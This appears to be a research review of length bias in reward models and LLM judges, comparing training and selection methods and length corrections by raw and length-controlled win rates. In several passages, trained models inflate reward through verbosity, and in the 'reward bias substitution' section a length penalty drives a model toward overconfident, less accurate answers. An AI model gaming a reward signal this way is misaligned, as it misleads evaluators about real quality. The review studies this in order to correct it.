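These tests make it hard to attribute the whole result to length bias in the judges, though each has a weakness. When a model is kept from ending a finished answer, the text it adds is likely to be poor. The human raters may have given longer answers credit for their extra content, which would be reasonable. They also compared the model trained on the longest answers only with the one trained on all of Alpaca, so the 71% doesn't show that people prefer selection by length to selection by rating.

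The advantage of training on the longest examples was also less consistent on other benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-2-13B had a raw win rate of 4.80% when trained on the longest examples, 4.87% when trained on the highly rated examples, and 5.64% when trained on LIMA. Yet the model trained on the longest examples gave answers about twice as long as those of the model trained on the highly rated ones. With Mistral-7B, the longest examples gave the highest AlpacaEval win rate of the three sets but the lowest MT-Bench score. On multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, where answer length can't sway a judge, training Llama-2-7B on either the longest or the highly rated examples raised scores by about one point over the base model.

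Rewriting the responses in the same 1,000 examples produced a gain that output length can't explain. Llama-2-7B's win rate rose from 3.16% when trained on the original responses to 6.00% when trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's revisions, while its average output fell from 1,810 to 1,732 characters. Raising the output limit lengthened the answers of the model trained on the original examples but left its win rate practically unchanged.

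Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also found that selecting long responses worked better than selecting for quality ratings or diversity. Models were trained on the longest 1,000 examples from each of Alpaca and Dolly, and on the longest 6% of WizardLM. Against models trained on highly rated examples, their wins exceeded their losses by 41 percentage points for Alpaca, 29 for Dolly and 6 for WizardLM. Alpaca's responses are mostly very short and WizardLM's are not, so selecting for length may help most when too many of a dataset's answers lack detail.

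To see why the judge, GPT-4, preferred the model trained on long responses, Shen also read 50 of that model's wins over the model trained on all of Alpaca. In 33 of them (66%), both answers met the request about equally well and GPT-4 chose the winner because it was more detailed. Shen agreed that the detail made these answers more helpful. In 4 others (8%), GPT-4 chose a worse answer because of its detail. The sample was small, and Shen did not examine ties or losses.

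When Shen removed "level of details" from the judging criteria and told GPT-4 not to let length influence it, 94% of the verdicts stayed the same. This could mean that length had little influence on the verdicts, or that the instruction had little influence on GPT-4.

Best-of-N chooses among answers to the same prompt, but both studies selected examples across prompts, so the long sets also contain different requests. Shen found that the verbs "write", "generate", "create" and "compose" accounted for 70% of the instructions in the long Alpaca set. The results therefore show that a preference for length can make a filter more useful, especially for a dataset of short answers, but they don't show that the longest of several answers to the same prompt is the best one to train on.

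### Win rates over repeated rounds

The studies above do not report length-controlled win rates. Comparing a model's gains in raw and length-controlled win rate after training gives a more direct estimate of length's contribution, because the controlled gain excludes the part that a regression fitted to the judge's preferences attributes to length. Most experiments that report both rates use preference optimisation rather than rejection sampling. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model trains on pairs of answers and learns to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

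Rejection-sampled fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the kept answers, so its own answers tend to be about as long. DPO also pushes the model away from the rejected answers. If those are usually shorter, nothing in the loss stops the model's answers from becoming much longer than any in the data.

In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, for three rounds on pairs ranked by a reward model. They also trained a version with a length penalty in the second and third rounds. The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 results, with length in characters.

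| Model | Length | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Round 1, no penalty | 2,058 | 30.5% | 29.4% |
| Round 3, no penalty | about 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% |
| Round 2, with penalty | 1,938 | 41.7% | 42.1% |
| Round 3, with penalty | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% |

(The paper's text gives a controlled rate of 12% for the third round without a penalty, but this appears to be the gap between the two rates in its results table.)

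Without the penalty, the raw rate rose by 45.2 percentage points and the controlled rate by 27.8, so the adjustment removed about 38% of the gain. It raised the starting model's rate by 5.3 points, because that model's answers were shorter than the baseline's, and lowered the final model's rate by 12.1 points.

The length-controlled gain may still overstate the improvement in quality. The GPT-4 baseline's answers average about 2,000 characters, so the final model's were probably longer on almost every prompt. In that case, the adjustment can leave much of the length advantage in place. Results on other benchmarks also cast doubt on the gain. On Arena-Hard, the win rate was 22.1% after one round of DPO and 18.1% after three rounds without the penalty, and the MT-Bench score also fell slightly. The researchers found that the very long answers contained meaningless repetition and needlessly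 complex reasoning.

The runs with a penalty show that a model can improve a great deal without writing longer responses. Between the first and third rounds, the controlled rate rose by 21 points while the average length hardly changed. The final model also had a higher controlled rate than the model whose responses had grown to 5,600 characters. However, accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 72.0% for the starting model to 65.8%.

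#### Results from 2026

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, May 2026) compared several methods, including newer ones, by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each from the same starting weights. Two of the methods, SPPO and GPO, work in rounds. In each round, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model estimates how each answer compares with the others, and training makes the better ones more likely. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduced SPPO, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced GPO.

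The researchers ran both with two kinds of reward model. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single score. A general preference model compares two answers along several learned dimensions, so it can represent cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The table shows the average length in characters, raw win rate and controlled win rate, in that order, in each cell after three rounds.

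| Method and reward model size | Bradley-Terry model | General preference model |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2 billion parameters | 2,136; 42.1%; 40.0% | 2,498; 45.6%; 36.1% |
| SPPO, 8 billion parameters | 1,948; 40.9%; 42.6% | 2,385; 41.6%; 39.5% |
| GPO, 2 billion parameters | 2,151; 44.2%; 42.2% | 2,582; 48.3%; 37.7% |
| GPO, 8 billion parameters | 1,969; 38.6%; 40.4% | 3,249; 41.5%; 39.0% |

In all four rows, switching to the general preference model made answers longer, raised the raw win rate and lowered the length-controlled win rate. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reported that general preference models consistently give higher win rates than Bradley-Terry models, but in these rows that is true only of the raw rates.

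Umer and colleagues say that these methods' controlled rates stalled while their answers grew longer. Their table covers only the final round, so it doesn't show when progress stopped, but it does show that the methods with the longest answers ended with lower controlled rates.

GPRL, the researchers' own method, also uses a general preference model, but it puts the dimensions on a common scale so that none can dominate the training signal, and it adjusts their weights if training starts to concentrate on one. The starting model's controlled rate was about 22.6%. With the larger reward model, it reached 49.8% after one pass through the data and 56.5% after three, while the average length fell from 1,721 characters after the first pass to 1,600 after the third. When the researchers applied GPRL to Qwen3-8B, the controlled rate rose by 11.4 points even though answers shortened from about 3,100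 to 2,186 characters.

Scaling the dimensions separately seems to affect answer length. Without it, answers averaged 2,104 characters instead of 1,600. The raw win rate was almost the same, at 47.9% instead of 48.3%, but the length-controlled win rate was 4.2 points lower.

Training also capped GPRL's answers at 512 tokens, or roughly 2,000 characters, which may have helped keep them short. Answers from a more conventional reinforcement learning method with the same setup averaged 1,893 characters. A stable length did not guarantee good results. Without the weight adjustment, the average answer grew by only 24 characters between the first and third passes, but the controlled rate peaked at 55.9% after the second pass and fell to 47.8% after the fifth, so the model must have been exploiting something other than length.

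GPRL's advantage depends heavily on the adjustment for length. Its raw win rate of 48.3% equals GPO's with the smaller general preference model, but its length-controlled rate is almost 19 points higher because its answers are about 1,000 characters shorter. If some of GPO's extra text was useful to readers, the real difference in quality is smaller than that gap. GPRL had a smaller lead on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, where it scored 38.0 out of 100 against 35.2 to 36.1 for SPPO and GPO with the larger reward models.

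### Best-of-N with both win rates

Best-of-N sampling at test time is closer to rejection-sampled fine-tuning than any of these training methods is, because it uses the same selection step. A few systems have both raw and length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates with and without best-of-N, so we can separate the effect of selection from that of earlier training.

Liu and colleagues applied best-of-n sampling to their length-penalised model, using the same reward model that had ranked its training pairs. Choosing the best of 8 answers raised the raw rate by 9.3 points and the length-controlled rate by 8.2. Choosing from 64 answers raised them by 12.7 and 11.1 points. In both cases, about 87% of the raw gain remained after adjusting for length.

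The selected answers were 214 characters longer with N = 8 and 295 characters longer with N = 64. Under the normal approximation, the length shift should have grown by 65% between these sample sizes, but it grew by only 38%. Either the reward model's preference for length weakens among the best answers, or few longer answers were available to select.

In March 2024, the AlpacaEval leaderboard, as reported by Dubois and colleagues, listed Samba-CoE-v0.2 with and without best-of-16 selection. Selection raised its raw win rate from 21.8% to 27.0% and its length-controlled win rate from 27.6% to 31.5%, so about 75% of the gain remained after controlling for length. Its answers became only 7% longer. For the SPPO model in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, best-of-16 added 3.9 points to the raw win rate and 3.6 to the length-controlled rate, so 92% of the gain remained.

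These percentages are rough, because the gains are small compared with the uncertainty in a win rate based on 805 prompts. The controlled win rate also adjusts only for length. Liu and colleagues' reward model was trained on GPT-4's rankings, and a GPT-4 model also judged AlpacaEval. If the reward model and the judge both favor a certain tone or format, selecting for it would raise the controlled rate without helping readers.

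A reward model and a judge that share a preference for length can inflate a model's measured quality. In early 2024, Snorkel AI's Mistral-based model ranked second to GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Snorkel AI's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we're not there anymore)* (2024) explains that the reward model and the benchmark's judge both scored longer responses higher, which encouraged the model to write longer ones. The company requested a length adjustment to the leaderboard, which lowered its own win rate by 4.9 points.

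Both DPO training and best-of-16 sampling contributed to the entry's length, so the drop combines their effects. According to the model card, Snorkel AI first trained the model with three rounds of DPO. In each round, the model wrote five answers per prompt, and training used the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked ones.

The most relevant result for a model fine-tuned on rejection-sampled answers is the *C2* experiment, in which the raw win rate was 42.1% and the length-controlled rate 41.3%. The small gap is encouraging, but measuring how much of the improvement came from length also requires both rates for the starting model. Suppose that model had a raw rate of 30% and a controlled rate of 35% because its answers were short. Fine-tuning would then have raised the raw rate by 12.1 points but the controlled rate by only 6.3, and length would account for almost half of the raw improvement.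 In the *RAFT* experiments, reward rose substantially while replies grew by only a few percent, which suggests that length need not play a large part, although reward is a different measure from win rate.

The table collects these results. Gains are in percentage points above the starting model, or above a 50% baseline where a judge compared two sets of answers directly. A dash marks a missing figure.

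| Setting | Method | Length change | Raw gain | Controlled gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, against human-written ones | PPO | longer | about +20 | about +15 |
| WebGPT / Stack / RLCD | PPO, learned reward model | +130% / +27% / +59% | +8 / +8 / +13 | — |
| WebGPT / Stack / RLCD | PPO, length-only reward | +18% / +24% / +66% | +6 / +9 / +14 | — |
| WebGPT / Stack / RLCD | Longest of eight, no training | +41% / +23% / +98% | −2 / +7 / +2 | — |
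| Llama-2-7B, against training on all of Alpaca | Fine-tuning on the 1,000 longest responses | about three times as long on AlpacaEval | — | +21, with raters told to ignore length |
| OpenChat-3.5 | Three rounds of DPO | about +300% | +45.2 | +27.8 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | Three rounds of DPO with length penalty | +49% | +37.9 | +32.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GPRL | — | — | +33.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPRL | −29% | — | +11.4 |
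| OpenChat-3.5 after penalised DPO | Best-of-8 at test time | +10% | +9.3 | +8.2 |
| OpenChat-3.5 after penalised DPO | Best-of-64 at test time | +14% | +12.7 | +11.1 |
| Samba-CoE-v0.2 | Best-of-16 at test time | +7% | +5.2 | +3.9 |
| SPPO model | Best-of-16 at test time | — | +3.9 | +3.6 |
| Snorkel AI's Mistral model | Three rounds of DPO, then best-of-16 | — | — (final rate 34.9%) | — (final rate 30.0%) |
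| Qwen3-8B in *C2* | Rejection-sampled fine-tuning, N = 8 | — | — (final rate 42.1%) | — (final rate 41.3%) |

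## Taking length out of the filter, and what it costs

A developer whose filter favours long answers can train a different reward model, adjust the scores of the existing one, or keep the scores and change the rule for picking a winner. Any of these can shorten the selected answers, but they can also make the filter worse at finding good ones. In the earlier best-of-16 example, length bias removed only about 9% of the possible gain in quality. A correction that throws away much of the information in the scores can easily remove more.

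### Changing how the reward model learns

The simplest correction is to balance the training data by removing comparisons until the longer response wins half of those that remain, and then train an ordinary reward model on them. When Singhal and colleagues did this on WebGPT, the correlation with length disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing.

ODIN, a method from 2024, keeps all the comparisons and gives the reward model two output layers, or heads. Training makes the length head's score follow length and keeps the quality head's score uncorrelated with it. The two heads together have to predict the annotators' choices. The developer then discards the length head and filters with the quality head.

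Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, tested both methods on WebGPT with reward models built on Vicuna-7B.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Pooled correlation with length | Errors where people preferred the longer response | Errors where people preferred the shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
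| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |

These error rates imply that people preferred the longer response in about 59% of the test pairs. A program that only counted words would reach 59% accuracy, the same as the model trained on balanced data. So the corrected models lost some of their accuracy because they stopped using a shortcut that works on this test. But both made more errors when people preferred the longer response, which suggests they now lean slightly towards short ones.

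A developer can also add comparisons instead of removing them. A *counterfactual pair* is two versions of one response that differ only in length, with the padded version labelled as worse. This might not take many pairs, since about 100 were enough to create a preference for lists in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. But it is hard to write a longer version that changes nothing else. If a language model pads the responses clumsily, the reward model may learn to recognise clumsy padding and still favour long answers that read well. Too many such pairs could also teach it to penalise length.

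#### Training against a fitted curve

Zhao and colleagues, whose fitted length curve flattened at about 100 tokens, also used such a curve to correct the reward model. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts with a length-biased reward model and a small network that predicts its scores from length alone. Training alternates between the two every eight steps. The small network updates its curve, then the reward model learns to predict the annotators' choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with that curve. Because the curve can bend, the method can correct strongly among short replies and hardly at all among long ones.

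After the correction, the Qwen-based model's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% where people had preferred the longer reply and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% where they had preferred the shorter one. Overall accuracy barely changed. By these figures, the corrected model chose the longer reply in about 57% of pairs, down from 65% and close to the 58% of pairs in which people did.

The researchers then used each scorer to pick the best of eight answers and compared the picks with ordinary answers from the same fine-tuned model. Each cell gives the average length, the raw win rate and the length-controlled win rate.

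| Scorer | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 148 tokens; 73.8%; 68.3% | 179 tokens; 65.8%; 62.9% |
| Linear length penalty | 144 tokens; 74.5%; 69.2% | 158 tokens; 65.6%; 62.7% |
| ODIN | 115 tokens; 75.6%; 71.4% | 168 tokens; 65.2%; 63.5% |
| FiMi-RM | 125 tokens; 76.4%; 72.6% | 123 tokens; 67.8%; 66.7% |

With FiMi-RM, the picks became 16% shorter for Qwen and 31% shorter for Gemma, and both win rates rose. In this test, the judge detected no harm from taking length out of the filter. But the controlled rate rose by only about four points, and ODIN and FiMi-RM are too close on Qwen to rank.

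### Adjusting finished scores

If retraining is too expensive, the developer can correct the scores afterwards. A linear penalty needs only the score and the length:

corrected score = score − α · length.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, set α to 0.001 per character and tested the penalty on 33 reward models. It raised their average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses, by 2.18 points. But reward models use very different score scales, so one value of α does not suit them all. The penalty had no effect on one model's sensitivity to verbose and concise answers. It overcorrected another, and the rank correlation between that model's chatbot ranking and AlpacaEval 2.0's fell from 0.89 to 0.72.

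Their alternative, local regression, estimates the correction from the scores themselves. For each length, the method takes the scored responses closest to it in length, fits a line to their scores with more weight on the nearest ones, and reads off the predicted score. Then

corrected score = score − predicted score at that length.

The method needs no human labels and processed 300,000 responses in 30 seconds on one processor. On RewardBench, it raised average accuracy by 3.11 points and reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.29 to 0.02, while the linear penalty reduced it to 0.21.

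Local regression treats the average score at each length as bias. This is correct only if long and short responses are equally good on average. If better responses tend to be longer, the method removes some of the score they earned for quality along with the bias. Huang and colleagues therefore let the user subtract only part of the predicted score.

#### Removing a direction from the activations

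*Mechanistic reward shaping*, the method in *One Bias After Another*, makes the correction inside the reward model. Just before the final layer, the model represents a response as a long list of numbers, the vector h. The researchers averaged this vector over long responses and over short responses to the same prompts. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. The method removes the part of h that lies along p:

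h_new = h − (p · h) p.

If the final layer is linear with weights w, this changes the score by a simple amount:

corrected score = score − (w · p)(p · h).

The factor w · p is the same for every response and measures how much the reward model raises its score for verbosity. The factor p · h measures how strongly the model represents a given response as verbose. If a reward model penalises verbosity, w · p is negative and the correction raises the scores of verbose responses, so the method can correct a bias for or against length.

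Removing the direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Separately, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell long responses from short ones using these vectors, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier. The second classifier did no better than chance with the AllenAI model, but it still scored 0.77 with the smallest Skywork model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a single direction may not hold all the information about length.

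#### Editing individual neurons

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons instead. They look for the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length or one of four other features: paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks and words repeated from the prompt. When the reward model scores a response, they fix these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values.

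To compare this method with the two score corrections, they had two reward models, FsfairX and GRM, rank five answers to each of 60,000 prompts. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on the best and worst answers. Each cell gives the average length in characters, the raw win rate and the length-controlled win rate.

| Correction | FsfairX | GRM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,368; 49.7%; 37.8% | 2,193; 47.5%; 37.5% |
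| Linear penalty | 1,881; 46.9%; 44.0% | 1,571; 40.2%; 44.5% |
| Local regression | 1,929; 47.1%; 43.1% | 2,119; 47.6%; 39.8% |
| Neuron edits | 2,345; 51.2%; 39.5% | 2,201; 50.1%; 41.9% |

With GRM, the linear penalty raised the controlled rate by 7 points and lowered the raw rate by 7. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much readers would value the 600 characters the penalty removed. The neuron edits raised both rates but hardly changed the length of the answers. The gains therefore probably come from something other than shorter answers, perhaps the other four features, although the researchers present them as avoiding the trade-off. On RewardBench, the edits also barely raised FsfairX's accuracy on pairs with a shorter preferred response, from 77.9% to 78.0%, while local regression raised it to 86.0%.

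### Changing the rule for picking a winner

The third option is to keep the scores as they are and change how the filter uses them. The developer can consider only candidates within a certain length range, reject any that are too much longer than the original draft, or take the shortest candidate whose score is close to the best.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, and the model writes five answers.

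- Answer A (90 tokens) recommends blotting and rinsing.
- Answer B (140 tokens) adds a cleaning solution.
- Answer C (180 tokens) also warns the user to test the solution on a hidden spot.
- Answer D (260 tokens) adds advice on old stains.
- Answer E (380 tokens) contains the same advice as D, plus an introduction and a summary that repeat it.

The table shows the scores under each rule. A dash means that the rule excludes the answer.

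| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest original score | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 | E |
| Quality head only | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | C |
| Linear penalty, 0.004 per token | 0.84 | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.46 | 1.08 | C |
| Local regression | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | D |
| Length direction removed | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.7 | D |
| Best between 150 and 300 tokens | – | – | 2.2 | 2.5 | – | D |
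| Best at most 20% longer than a 150-token draft | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.2 | – | – | C |
| Shortest within 0.15 of the top score | – | – | – | 2.5 | 2.6 | D |

The quality-head scores and the amounts removed with the length direction (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9) are invented, as are the scores the regression predicts for the five lengths (1.1, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2). Balanced data, counterfactual pairs, FiMi-RM and neuron edits would also give each answer a new score, and the filter would keep the highest-scoring answer.

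All the corrections reject E, whose extra length is repetition, but only some keep the advice on old stains. Their settings matter as much as the choice of method. If this reward model's scores were all ten times as large, the same linear penalty would keep E. With a margin of 0.5 instead of 0.15, the last rule would keep C.

A length range or cap controls the length of the kept answer but doesn't limit how far its score can fall below the top score. The margin rule limits that gap. With a margin of 0.15, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would choose the top-scored answer over the kept one at most 54% of the time. But if all the answers within the margin are long, the kept answer will be long too.

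A single range also discards good answers to prompts that need more or less text than the range allows. The developer can instead divide the candidates into several length bands, pick a band with probability proportional to the number of candidates in it, and keep the best answer in that band. With bands below 150, from 150 to 300 and above 300 tokens, the filter would keep B 40% of the time, D 40% and E 20%. The kept answer would average 236 tokens, compared with 210 for the candidates and 380 under the original rule.

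#### A related rule in reinforcement learning

*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea behind the margin rule, that brevity should count mainly when quality is similar, to reinforcement learning. The training method draws 16 answers per prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. If a developer first adds a brevity bonus to the rewards, the average also rises. An answer that scored 2.0 in a group averaging 1.9 would count as good, but if bonuses for other answers raise the average to 2.1, training will make it less likely. In a test on stored answers, one existing method reversed 11.7% of these judgements when rewards were graded, but only 0.3% when the researchers reduced the rewards to pass or fail.

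Weng and colleagues instead use quality alone to decide which answers are above average. They give a bonus to the shorter answers in that group, and make it larger when the group's scores are close together. On two models, this made answers about 32% shorter than training for quality alone did, and kept 98% to 102% of the quality gain. Two other length-control methods kept 68% to 76% of the gain at similar lengths. The result supports using length as a secondary criterion, but it doesn't show how well a margin rule would work in rejection sampling.

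### Adaptive correction

Most of these corrections treat length the same way for every prompt. Bu and colleagues argue that this harms responses to prompts that call for a long answer. They expect users to want more detail when asking for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old than when asking what makes garlic taste hot, where a direct answer is enough.

Their reply is adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM). Like ODIN, it trains a quality head and a length head, but it keeps both and adds a third head that reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

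score = quality score + weight for this prompt × length score.

In the carpet example, suppose the length head gives the five answers scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. If those scores have a weight of 0, the filter keeps C, as ODIN does. With a weight of 0.5 it keeps D. A weight of 1 restores the original scores, so the filter keeps E.

ALBM's accuracy on WebGPT was 63.2%, compared with 62.2% for the ordinary model. ALBM's error rate was 30.5% where people had preferred the longer response, compared with 45.1% for ODIN. It rose to 46.6% where people had preferred the shorter one. The researchers call these groups length-sensitive and length-neutral, but they sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses, and an annotator may have chosen a longer response because it was correct. A comparison across four Reddit forums, on academia, cooking, baking and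 legal advice, is more relevant. The link between length and human ratings varied by forum, and ALBM's reliance on length followed that variation more closely than ODIN's did.

When Bu and colleagues used the reward models for PPO, answers averaged 261 tokens with the ordinary model, 228 with ALBM, 206 with ODIN and 125 with balanced data. GPT-4o rated ALBM's answers better than the ordinary model's on 37% of prompts and worse on 28%. A judge's bias toward longer answers can't explain that lead, because ALBM's answers were shorter. The same bias might explain part of ALBM's advantage over ODIN, whose answers were shorter still and were rated better than the ordinary model's on 28% of prompts and worse on 31%.

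ALBM therefore addresses the objection to uniform correction reasonably well, at least in reinforcement learning. But it learns the prompt weights from the same annotators' choices, so if annotators habitually favour long answers to some kinds of question without good reason, ALBM will restore that preference too.

### When the pooled correlation falls and selection gets worse

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth and colleagues, May 2026) examines the effects of using corrected scores to choose answers. Its selection experiment, which also appears in *One Bias After Another*, uses the five reward models from the maths test described earlier. Each model picked the best of 64 answers from a small Llama model using its original scores, its scores after local regression, and its scores after the length direction was removed.

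In the earlier comparison, the local regression correction cut the average size of the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. The table shows the within-prompt correlations and the length-controlled win rates against the uncorrected model's picks.

| Reward model | Correlation, original | After regression | After direction removal | Win rate, regression | Win rate, direction removal |
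|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After regression, three of the four newer models had a stronger within-prompt correlation between reward and length than before, and all four now favoured shorter answers. Two of them chose significantly worse answers. The effects on win rates were small, at most 1.8 points in either direction.

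The Peru, egg and pension example shows how this can happen. Within each prompt, the score fell by 0.01 per word, but across all nine answers it rose by about 0.009 per word. Subtracting that pooled trend brings the pooled correlation to zero but nearly doubles the per-word penalty within each prompt, to 0.019. In the carpet example, if the pooled curve were steeper and predicted scores of 0.9, 1.5, 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1, the filter would keep B, which lacks the warning about testing the solution.

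On grade-school maths, regression erred in the other direction. All four newer models started with within-prompt correlations near zero, and regression raised them to between 0.07 and 0.15. Hard problems probably get long solutions with low scores, so subtracting the pooled trend raises the scores of long solutions relative to short ones. The share of selected solutions that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with AllenAI's model, and from 62.1% to 61.2% on average over the five models.

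Removing the length direction did better. On AlpacaEval, it brought the within-prompt correlations closer to zero for all five models and improved the choices of four. It also raised average maths accuracy to 62.8%, with most of that gain coming from the DeBERTa model. It probably helped that the direction came from comparing long and short answers *to the same prompt*. But a correlation of zero doesn't guarantee a better filter. AllenAI's model chose worse on AlpacaEval even though its correlation had moved almost to zero, perhaps because its slight preference for short answers had been useful.

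### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

The paper's other main experiment uses reinforcement learning instead of best-of-N selection. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 units from the score for every 100 tokens. They trained four models at each setting. Stated confidence is the probability the model gives that its own answer is right.

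| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA questions | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The strongest penalty shortened the responses as intended. But the model also became more confident while getting more factual questions wrong, and its confidence predicted less reliably which answers were right. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy roughly unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked without side effects.

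The researchers call this *reward bias substitution*, because training that can no longer increase reward through length does so through some other trait. They suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, which adds words and already tends to score lower with reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, the five reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty.

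This explanation is plausible for confidence but less so for the lost accuracy. The researchers did not measure whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence after training, or whether the model refused more questions. The experiment covers one model, one reward model and one set of prompts, and the 95% interval for the lowest TriviaQA figure is wide, from 0.29 to 0.52. The model showed no clear change in how often it agreed with users who wrongly challenged a correct answer.

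The size of these effects doesn't carry over to rejection sampling, which can only choose among the candidates it has.

### Why fixed test data cannot reveal the problem

Developers usually check a correction on responses collected in advance, often from other models. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed on such data can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another trait or lowers quality. This holds even if developers know the true quality of every test response.

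The proof pairs the same reward model, correction and test set with four different starting models, so the test results are identical in all four cases. The starting models differ in how length correlates with quality and other traits in their answers. When training stops rewarding length, it also stops encouraging whatever correlates with length in those answers. In the proof's example, the change in average quality is −Cov(length, quality) / β, where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The correction therefore lowers average quality if the starting model's longer answers tend to be better, and raises it if they tend to be worse.

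A similar calculation works for selection. Suppose a score is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each with a standard deviation of 1, and confidence is unrelated to the other two. Suppose also that a correction removes the length term completely. The table shows the average shift in each trait under best-of-16, in standard deviations, before and after the correction, using the normal approximation.

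| Correlation of length with quality among the candidates | Length | Confidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 → 0 | 1.02 → 1.25 | 1.02 → 1.25 |
| +0.5 | 1.32 → 0.62 | 0.88 → 1.25 | 1.32 → 1.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.62 → −0.62 | 1.25 → 1.25 | 0.62 → 1.25 |

The same correction doubles the quality gain for one set of candidates and slightly reduces it for another. In the first two rows, it also makes the kept answers more confident, although confidence is unrelated to length in this example. With or without the correction, best-of-16 picks an answer about 1.77 standard deviations above the average score, so when length no longer contributes to the score, the other traits account for more of that distance.

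Fixed tests are still somewhat informative. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments by Wen and colleagues in which reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with their performance in best-of-N selection and 0.61 with their performance in PPO. A test can also avoid the problem if its responses come from the model the developer intends to filter. This is easy for rejection sampling, because the developer has already sampled and scored the candidates.

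### What to measure on the selected responses

The developer can run best-of-N twice on the same candidates, once with the original scores and once with the corrected ones, and compare the picks. The comparison needs a measure of true quality as well as the changes in length, confidence and sycophancy mentioned earlier. For maths, this measure can be the share of correct answers. For chat, it should come from people or from a judge that doesn't share the reward model's training or criteria, because a judge that shares either could have the same biases.

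The within-prompt correlation should accompany any pooled one. *Reward Bias Substitution* also advises repeating the comparison with candidates from at least two unrelated models, and reporting how much the correction changes the spread of the scores. Changing the spread doesn't affect best-of-N, but it does affect reinforcement learning and any filter with a fixed threshold or margin.

If quality falls under the full correction, the developer can try a quarter, half and three quarters of it. If quality improves at one of these strengths, the full correction was too strong. If quality is lower at every strength, the length term probably contained useful information about quality, and no weaker version of the same correction will help.

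The paper reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward models or preference training. None reported enough of these measurements to show that its method removed one bias without strengthening another. Twelve showed better results on the outputs of trained models or on selected answers, so there is less evidence about side effects than about benefits.
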